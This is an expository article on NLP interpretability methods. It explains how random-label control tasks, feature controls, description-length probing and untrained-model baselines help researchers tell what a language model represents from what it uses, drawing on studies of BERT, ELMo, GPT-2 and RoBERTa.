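# Control tasks and pass thresholds for telling what a trained model represents from what it uses

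## Representing a feature and using it

A control task is a supplementary experiment that researchers run to find out what information a trained language model holds about a piece of text, and whether the model uses that information when it produces an answer. These are separate questions, though researchers have often taken an answer to one as an answer to the other.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ask why a model would rely on one feature when it also represents a better one. Their example is BERT, a language model from 2018, which can learn to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. After that training, it accepts "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet researchers can recover who did what to whom from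 BERT's internal numbers with over 90% accuracy.

### Terms

A language model is a program made of many layers of arithmetic, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program predicts text well. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of English, according to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). In this phase, called pretraining, it was trained to fill in hidden words and to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text.

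Each layer of the model computes lists of numbers, called internal activations, with one list for every word or piece of a word in the input sentence. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each produces 768 numbers per word piece.

A *feature* is a property that is true or false of an input, such as "the sentence contains an adjective" or "the lawyer is the one who followed". A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the simplest kind as

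ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. The model's own weights normally stay fixed while the probe learns, so that the model cannot rearrange its activations to suit the probe.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a particular task. Researchers typically add a small output layer for that task, then adjust the weights of the layer and the model together.

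A model *represents* a feature if its activations hold information about the feature in a form that a probe or further training can exploit. It *uses* the feature if the output its later layers compute depends on that information, meaning that changing only the information would change the output on at least some inputs.

### Where the two observations come from

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. The researchers then wrote new pairs for which predicting entailment whenever the two sentences share the same words gives the wrong answer. On pairs that only swapped subject and object, BERT scored 0%, where guessing would have given 50%. A score that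 far below chance suggests that BERT was consistently applying a wrong rule rather than being confused.

The training data favored that rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it gives the right label for about 89% of these pairs. The exceptions are weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

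The "over 90%" comes from Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*. They froze BERT and trained a probe to name a phrase's role from BERT's representations of that phrase and a verb in the same sentence. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher. The probe reached 91.3 on the smaller BERT and 92.3 on the larger one. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's labels that were right with the share of the true labels it found, so calling them "accuracy" is imprecise. The same probe reached 75.4 and 76.5 on BERT's word vectors alone, before the model had combined them with any context. Knowing which words are present is therefore enough to get much of the score, and BERT's processing of context adds about 16 points.

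The two results also come from different models. Tenney and colleagues probed the pretrained BERT, whereas the 0% comes from a fine-tuned copy. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on so much less text had destroyed what BERT had learned about subjects and objects, and they cited earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects. That judgement is reasonable, but it does not rest on a measurement of the fine-tuned copy.

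### Why a successful probe does not show use

Researchers train a probe to match labels they supply, without using the model's answers. The probe will succeed if the information is anywhere in the activations, even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues mention that such unused information can be left over from earlier processing.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) kept only the MNLI pairs in which every main verb is in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. They trained sentence-reading networks of an older type than BERT on these pairs, then probed the networks for tense. The probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one network and 82.9% on the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, against a baseline of 50%. It could therefore read tense almost as well when the training task gave the network no use for it.

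Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the figures for this network fell to about 63%, but they were still above the baseline and almost the same whether or not the task required tense. In an artificial version, the networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers scattered the letter *c* through half the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. They call the cut-down training sets "control datasets", which are different from the control tasks described below.

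Newer models show a similar gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of simpler components, to find the components the probe weighted most and those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing components from both groups flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe therefore drew on components that affected the model's answers to different degrees, and its accuracy could not show which ones the model used.

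In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six sizes of the Pythia language models through eight stages of training. A probe could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest stage onward. However, in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no effect distinguishable from that of random pushes. Pushing at a single layer is a weak test, and the model may have used the information in some other way. The result is still evidence against assuming that pushing along a probe's direction will change a model's behaviour.

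### Why a failure in behaviour does not show absence

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models, including BERT and the Decomposable Attention model, and both of these scored close to zero when the shared-word rule was wrong. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, so "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer" are the same collection of words to the model, and it cannot represent who followed whom. It fails on swapped pairs just as BERT does, so the test scores alone cannot show whether a model lacks the information or has it but relies on something else.

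McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 training pairs built on the same patterns as their test, none of them identical to a test pair. BERT then did very well, while the order-blind model still failed wherever word order mattered. BERT may have represented subjects and objects all along and started using them only after the added training, or it may have learned the patterns themselves from the 30,000 examples. When the researchers withheld some patterns from the added data, BERT handled some of those correctly and got others entirely wrong. It scored 0% on passive sentences labeled "entailment" after training that included only non-entailed passives.

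A probe can sometimes find the missing information directly. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. A probe that fails is harder to interpret, because it may be too weak to detect the feature in the form the model represents it. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the probe scored low, so the property is not there" among the inappropriate uses of the method.

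Another fine-tuned copy of BERT might not score 0%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the added output layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs, but their scores on the subject–object swap ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Every copy began with the same representations, so those representations cannot explain the spread. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore differ between fine-tuning runs, and a result from one run is weak evidence about the others.

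Lovering and colleagues propose that whether a model uses a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with a rival, and on how much of the fine-tuning data counts against the rival. They add that they have not established that this relationship is causal.

### Two explanations to exclude, and two kinds of control

The claim that a model represents a feature but does not use it is open to two objections. The first is that the probe, or the fine-tuning, may have learned the answer itself, so a high score would not show that the model already represented the feature. The second is that the model may have ignored the feature because it never represented it, so ignoring it would not reveal a preference. Researchers have developed a control for each objection, but unfortunately both are called a "control task".

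Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes with a *random-label control*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task (45 tags for parts of speech), and each word kept its label wherever it occurred. The model cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, because they were drawn afterwards, and grammar does not predict them. The probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe with enough capacity to do this could have learned the real task in much the same way, so a good probe scores low on the control and high on the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still gives memorised word identities as the reason for running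 such a control.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a test collection called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set to test whether a model prefers one feature to another. They first fine-tuned the model on a *feature control*, a task whose labels unambiguously follow a single feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". A high score is the desired result because it indicates that the model represents the feature in a form that fine-tuning can exploit. If the score is low, a later apparent preference for another feature means little, because the model could not have used this one.

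A control score of 95% is therefore a bad result on a random-label control but a pass on a feature control. A high random-label score discredits the probe and leaves the question about the model open, whereas a low feature-control score is a reason to leave the model out of the comparison.

| | Random-label control | Feature control |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Hewitt and Liang | Warstadt and colleagues |
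| Labels | Random, one per word | Follow one feature unambiguously |
| What learns the task | The probe; the model stays frozen | The model, through fine-tuning |
| Good result | Low score | High score |
| Explanation it excludes | The probe memorised the answer | The model ignored the feature because it never represented it |

A sceptic can also object that fine-tuning itself may have taught the model the answer to a feature control. Warstadt and colleagues note that a classifier can score perfectly even on random labels if its test sentences are similar enough to its training sentences. They therefore scored their feature controls on sentence patterns that were not in the fine-tuning data and, where a task depended on particular words, on new words as well.

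## Checking a probe with random labels

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a singular noun, an adverb, a preposition and so on. A probe that does this well may be picking up grammatical information in the model's activations. Or it may have learned from its training examples that "lawyer" is usually a noun, in which case it needs the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang designed their random-label control to measure how much a probe can achieve by such memorising.

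### Building the control

They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators had given every word one of 45 tags. They replaced these with the random tags, one per distinct word, and drew common tags more often so that the control had about the same mix of labels as the real task. Then they trained a new probe of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations. They calculated selectivity by subtracting this probe's accuracy on held-out sentences from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

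Suppose "lawyer" is randomly assigned the label "adverb" and "judge" the label "preposition". The label of "lawyer" does not help a probe predict the label of "judge", because the labels are assigned independently. The rest of the sentence does not help either, because "lawyer" has the same label in every sentence. The probe therefore has to memorise each word's label separately.

If a word never occurred in the probe's training sentences, the probe has no stored label for it and has to guess. Let s be the share of test words that also occurred in training, and c the accuracy of guessing. The highest score a probe can expect is then

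s + (1 − s)c.

For example, if s is 97% and c is 10%, the ceiling is 97.3%. A probe that scores close to its ceiling has memorised nearly all the labels it could.

### Results on ELMo

The 2019 experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word vectors and two more layers that combine each word with its context. Hewitt and Liang trained most of their probes on the first context layer. The simplest was a linear probe, which computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the activations. Others had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which let them combine activations in more complicated ways.

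| Probe on ELMo's first context layer | Real tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger one differ by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the control. ELMo produces 1,024 numbers per word, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the larger one has over a million. The larger probe seems to have used most of its extra capacity for memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the control is far above what guessing among 45 tags would give.

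Researchers commonly use dropout, which switches off a random part of a network during training, to stop the network from fitting its training examples too closely, but it did not make this probe more selective. The likely reason is that most words recur, so a label memorised for a word also helps on new sentences, and dropout does not discourage learning that carries over to new sentences. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise random ones.

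The larger probe also often tagged a singular name ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name. The linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them itself, in which case the category came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Choosing the most selective probe can mean losing accuracy on a harder task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single table of weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6.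 (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

A negative value means that the random task was easier for this probe than the real one, but ELMo may still contain the information. The larger probe was 3.3 points more accurate on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

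### The control score also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task. The model cannot have learned the labels, which did not exist when it was trained, but the probe still has to identify each word from the model's activations, and some activations make this easier than others.

In their comparison of ELMo's layers, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the first context layer and 96.6% on the second. Earlier studies had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% and 65.2%, so the probe memorised less from the second layer, presumably because word identity is harder to recover further from the word vectors. The first layer's small lead on the real tags may therefore come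 from easier access to word identity. Hewitt's companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, adds that these results reopen the question of which layer is better but don't settle it.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) provides a stronger demonstration, in which GPT-2 was probed without a classifier on its activations. The study kept the model's weights fixed and trained 200 artificial "words", each a list of numbers, to place before each input so that the model would predict the tag as the next word. This prompting probe scored 94.28% on the real tags, slightly above a conventional probe with hidden layers and well above a linear one. It also scored 74.48% on the random-label control, the highest of the three, which made it the least selective.

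Li and colleagues then repeated the control on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The prompting probe's score fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, compared with 6.58% for always guessing the most common label. The score of the probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. If the control measured only a probe's own capacity, these scores should have stayed about the same.

Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. It is a fair way to compare probes on one layer. When researchers use it to compare layers or models, they mix differences in how well each one represents the feature with differences in how easily a probe can identify words from it. The prompting probe is an extreme case because its artificial words act through all 12 layers of GPT-2, which makes it hard to separate the probe from the model. Li and colleagues conclude from the probe's failure on the random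 copy that it learns little by itself. They also mention that the noise in a random model may prevent this kind of probe from learning at all, and their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Information and ease of extraction

A more basic objection is that there is nothing to separate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R:

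I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T, in bits, before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy, in bits, is never below H(T | R). Subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and rejecting a probe because it can memorise makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

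They also draw a conclusion that counts against their own measure. If every sentence produces different activations, someone could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its activations. BERT's activations would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text, and a perfect probe would only yield facts about the language. Hewitt's essay makes a similar point about cameras. A network trained on a camera's photographs can recognise objects, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognise them.

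To find out what a model represents, researchers thus need to know how easily a probe can extract the information, not how much of it there is. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction. They don't define it rigorously, but recommend that future work do so.

They also have two complaints about the control task. One is that it removes ambiguity. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in other sentences, but it always has the same control tag, so the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table. They are right, and the two tasks therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the model, so a selectivity of 26 can't be read as the amount of grammar the model represents.

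The other complaint is that memorising is a normal part of knowing a language, so researchers should not penalise it. This is less convincing, because the penalty is for memorising by the probe, not by the model. If the model had memorised during pretraining that "lawyer" is a noun, that would help a probe predict the real tags but not the random ones, so selectivity would go up.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of them in a plain code. Both then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags.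 The length of the whole message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(y | x),

where K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the number sent in plain code, and pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct tag y from the activations x. A tag costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and about 3.3 bits if the probability was one tenth. The message is short when a probe can learn the task from a few examples. Random labels make it long, because every new word comes with a label that nobody could have predicted.

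Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control (%) | Message length: real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because each word has only one random tag, while the probe cannot distinguish the noun "love" from the verb without context. Message length still separated the two tasks for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them.

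They also used a second code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes unneeded units during training. On the first context layer, this left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitably small probe by hand.

Message length can also be used to compare ELMo's layers. The real tags take 96 kilobits on the first context layer and 115 on the second, so the first is better by this measure, although the second is more selective. Selectivity is higher on the second layer because memorising is harder there, not because the real tags are easier to extract. Description length is therefore more direct evidence of which layer makes the tags easier to extract, but it doesn't show why, since easy access to word identity also shortens the message for the real tags.

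### Untrained models as a baseline

Another check is to keep the original labels but run the same probe on a model with random weights instead of the trained one. If the probe does equally well on both models, its score is no evidence that training put the feature in the trained model.

Such baselines can perform about as well as the trained model. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network that mixes in context at random. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the result, against 96.6% on ELMo's second context layer. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo. The linear probe's selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo, though the accuracies alone would suggest that the second layer adds almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang infer that the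 probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and had to use other information in ELMo. This is plausible, though it assumes that a probe that can memorise words for the control also does so for the real task.

Description length shows the difference between trained and random layers more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov trained probes to name a phrase's grammatical type, such as "noun phrase", using ELMo and a version of it with random weights everywhere above the word vectors. Encoding the labels took 1,149 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 1,081 from the first random layer above them and 570 from the first trained one, so nearly all of the improvement came from training. The corresponding accuracies were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%.

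*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison a standard statistical test, with the random network as the null hypothesis. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a common analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a probe on a completely randomised BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. A probe on a trained model can therefore beat chance by a wide margin without beating a probe on the random network, and only the second comparison shows an effect of training. The paper also suggests resetting only some of the model's layers, or using a partly trained copy, to find out which part of the training matters.

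### Random labels for other tasks

Barez and colleagues include a control-task baseline among their standards for probing studies, but the original method only works for tasks that label single words. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used it for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer of seven models, except for Igbo, which had little training data. For two other tasks, classifying news articles by topic and finding names, they used untrained models as the baseline instead, because giving each word a random label does not apply to whole articles, and they saw no obvious way to extend it to names of several words.

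Other researchers attach the random labels to something else a probe might recognise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* uses some probes to predict how often words occur together, and its control gives one random value to each pair or triple of words. The general rule is to identify a shortcut that could produce a high score, then build a control that a probe can solve only by using that shortcut.

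In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas studied chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They took the activations at each step and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not, and used a linear probe to predict this label. Earlier positions in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so they had to deal with the fact that a probe could predict the label fairly well from position alone.

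Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

- The *origin control* gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can only solve it by recovering the position, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recover the word.
- The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and a probe can only solve the task by predicting that rate.

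They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering example above a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5. The averages over 25 reasoning tasks were:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that probes could recover position to some extent. But the actual differences in success rate between positions accounted for only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, far too little to explain the real scores. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 25 tasks in both models.

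Neither control excludes every shortcut. The researchers tested each question with a probe that had not trained on it, so the probe could not score well by memorising individual questions. It could still have learned what easy questions look like, or that certain words tend to come with a correct answer. Shuffling the labels destroys those patterns along with the one they were studying, so a probe that relied on them would also score higher than the control.

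A control can also swap labels between whole sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that track a running quantity through a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed at 50%, while the real probes came close to 100%, so the real probes had learned more than which labels are common at each position.

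*Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes a control for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The control assigns each question a random answer from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at one place in the model and below 10 at another. This control is weaker than it looks because five-fold cross-validation tests each probe only on questions it did not train on. Memorised answers don't help on those questions, so control accuracy should stay near 25% however large the probe is, and selectivity is then just accuracy above chance. Hewitt and Liang's control can expose memorising because the same words occur in both training and test sentences.

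Some researchers leave the control out for the same reason. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count the letters in a word, argues that random labels per word do not apply when the training and test sets share no words. In the ceiling formula, s is then zero, so the best possible control score is chance. Separating the words already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising them, though the probe could still learn the real task from other information in the activations.

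Where the control applies, it can change a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used probes with 1,024 hidden units and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's top ten. On a task about object colours, probes on six models scored 0.82 or more, which would have counted as a success. The control probes scored at least as high on all six models, including 0.882 against 0.824 on one version of Llama. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could fill its top ten with colour words without any information about the object. On a task about naming a word's category, the probes on two versions of Gemma scored at least 0.93 and their controls at most 0.20, a gap that memorising cannot explain.

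### Selectivity and use

High selectivity is good evidence that a model represents a feature if the control covers the likely shortcuts. Like any other probe score, it is no evidence that the model uses the feature. Replacing every layer above the probed one with random weights would make the model's answers useless but leave the selectivity unchanged.

Activations can affect the output even when a probe's selectivity is low. On one task about judging causes, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe scored 0.524 on Qwen, close to chance, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. But when they turned the model's activations towards a direction computed from the same recovering and failed examples, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%.

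## Checking that each feature is represented before testing preference

Random-label controls test what a probe can read from a model. To find out which of two features the model uses, researchers can fine-tune it on examples whose labels fit both features, then test it on examples where the two features predict opposite labels. Linguists call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus design, after Noam Chomsky's argument about how children learn grammar. The argument, as summarised in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), is that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same rules, so something must already incline them towards those rules.

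Warstadt and colleagues built their Mixed Signals Generalization Set on this design, with a feature control for every feature.

### The features

The set compares four linguistic features with five surface features:

| Type | Feature | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Contains an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Contains an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
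| Linguistic | Is a "control construction" | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | Begins with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
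| Surface | Has "the" before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse | The cat chased a mouse. |

"Sue is eager to sleep" is an example of the control construction, which is unrelated to control tasks. Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks similar, but there Sue is only the one who would sleep.

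A program can work out the surface features from the words, their order and their capital letters, but the linguistic features require knowledge of English that the string does not contain.

Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks, with 50,000 sentences each. The nine feature controls have 30,000 sentences each. A program generated all the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. They are grammatical but often odd, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". This should not matter, because the oddness is unrelated to any of the features.

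Warstadt and colleagues also tried using whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, as in "The little girl likes the big dog", but later dropped this feature. Only the most heavily pretrained model could learn it, even when the labels were unambiguous. Every other model would have had only one usable rule in an ambiguous task with this feature.

### One task from training to test

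One of the 20 tasks pairs "the main verb ends in -ing" with "the sentence contains *the*". The classifier receives each training sentence with a label of 1 or 0, but no indication of which property the label stands for.

| Purpose and label | Sentence | "-ing" main verb | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training, 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
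| Ambiguous training, 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Disambiguating test, 1 | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Disambiguating test, 0 | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

Training sentences labelled 1 have both properties and those labelled 0 have neither, so either rule gets all the training labels right. Both training sentences in the table contain a verb ending in "-ing", but it is the main verb only in the first. To apply the linguistic rule, the classifier therefore has to find the main verb, not just look for the letters "-ing".

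In the test sentences, the two properties no longer occur together. A classifier that learned the linguistic rule gives the sentence about impressing children a 1, while one that learned to detect "the" gives it a 0. The test sentences also follow different patterns from the training sentences.

A classifier could make errors just because the test patterns are new. To check for this, the generator also produces ambiguous sentences in those patterns, such as "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children", for which both rules give 1. If a classifier gets many of these wrong, it has failed to carry either rule over to the new patterns, and its answers on the disambiguating test are poor evidence of a preference.

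The two matching feature controls, one for the form of the main verb and one for the presence of "the", start from the same pretrained model.

### The linguistic bias score

The *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the linguistic labels on the disambiguating test set. Let TP and TN be the numbers of sentences labelled 1 and 0 that the classifier gets right. Let FN be the number of sentences labelled 1 that it calls 0, and FP the number labelled 0 that it calls 1. Then

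score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

If the two labels are equally common and the classifier follows the linguistic rule on the same share p of sentences with each label, the score reduces to 2p − 1. The score is 1 if the classifier follows the rule on every sentence, 0.5 if it does so on three quarters of them, 0 on half, and −1 on none. Because the surface feature always predicts the opposite label, a score of −1 means the classifier agrees with the surface feature on every sentence.

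Scores near 0 are harder to interpret. The classifier may be guessing, or it may follow one rule on some sentence patterns and the other rule on the rest. It could also have learned an unanticipated third rule that fits the training data.

### Two readings of −1

Suppose a classifier scores −1 on the task above, so it clearly relies on "the". The pretrained model may have represented both features, with fine-tuning settling on "the". But the classifier would get the same score if the pretrained model could not tell a main verb from any other verb, because "the" would then be the only available rule that fitted the labels.

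The control for the main-verb feature distinguishes these readings by testing whether the same pretrained model can learn to classify sentences by their main verb when nothing else predicts the labels. If it can, the model had an alternative to using "the", and the −1 reflects a preference. If it can't, the −1 is not evidence for or against a preference.

A score of 1 is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have been unable to pick up the surface feature. RoBERTa, the model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, splits some words into pieces, so even counting the words in a sentence is not trivial for it.

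An extreme score on the preference test is evidence that the model can use the feature it followed, so only the control for the other feature adds information. Researchers still need both controls because they don't know beforehand which feature the model will follow.

| Feature controls | Score near −1 | Score near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | The model prefers the surface feature | The model prefers the linguistic feature |
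| Linguistic control failed | No conclusion about preference, since the model had no alternative | Inconsistent results |
| Surface control failed | Inconsistent results | No conclusion about preference, since the model had no alternative |
| Both failed | Inconsistent results | Inconsistent results |

If the model fails the control for a feature but a classifier still reliably follows that feature on new sentences, the results are inconsistent. The fine-tuning run for the control may have gone wrong, or some third property may coincide with the feature in the ambiguous task. In either case, the results don't support a conclusion about preference. Warstadt and colleagues used a simpler rule and set aside any result for which either control scored below 0.7.

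A model can pass both controls even if one feature is harder for it to learn than the other. It might learn "contains *the*" from a handful of examples and need thousands for the main verb, yet score close to 1 on both. Its preference may simply be a difference in how easily it can extract the two features, which is roughly what Lovering and colleagues propose.

### The thirteen models

RoBERTa is a 2019 successor to BERT, trained on more text. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth model was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

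They fine-tuned each model with three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They also varied how much of the training data was ambiguous. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with disambiguating ones that carried the linguistic label, a procedure called *inoculation*. The number of runs per model was

3 learning rates × (9 controls + 20 ambiguous tasks × 4 amounts of inoculation) = 267,

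or 3,471 for all 13 models.

For the task above, one inoculating sentence is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase", with label 1. It has the same pattern as the training sentences but no "the". The training sets had about 10,000 examples, so the three amounts are about 10, 30 and 100 sentences. Even with 100 of them, looking for "the" gives the right label for 99% of the training data, so a classifier can ignore the exceptions with little loss of accuracy. Inoculation therefore shows how strong a surface preference is, and can distinguish models that all score close to −1 without it.

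The models differ in more than the number of words they were trained on. The researchers varied model size to avoid overfitting small training sets, and the models they selected for 1 million words have 45 million weights, whereas the others have 125 million. RoBERTa-base, the 30-billion-word model, was trained on news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books. It is also the only model trained on that much text, while the study has three models for each smaller amount. Any comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words therefore relies on a single model at the larger amount, and any difference could partly come from the type of text.

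### What pretraining changed, and when

Most models scored near the ceiling on most of the controls, but those trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and control-construction features. Even models trained on only 1 million words could learn to classify new sentences by the form of the main verb or by whether they contained an irregular past-tense verb.

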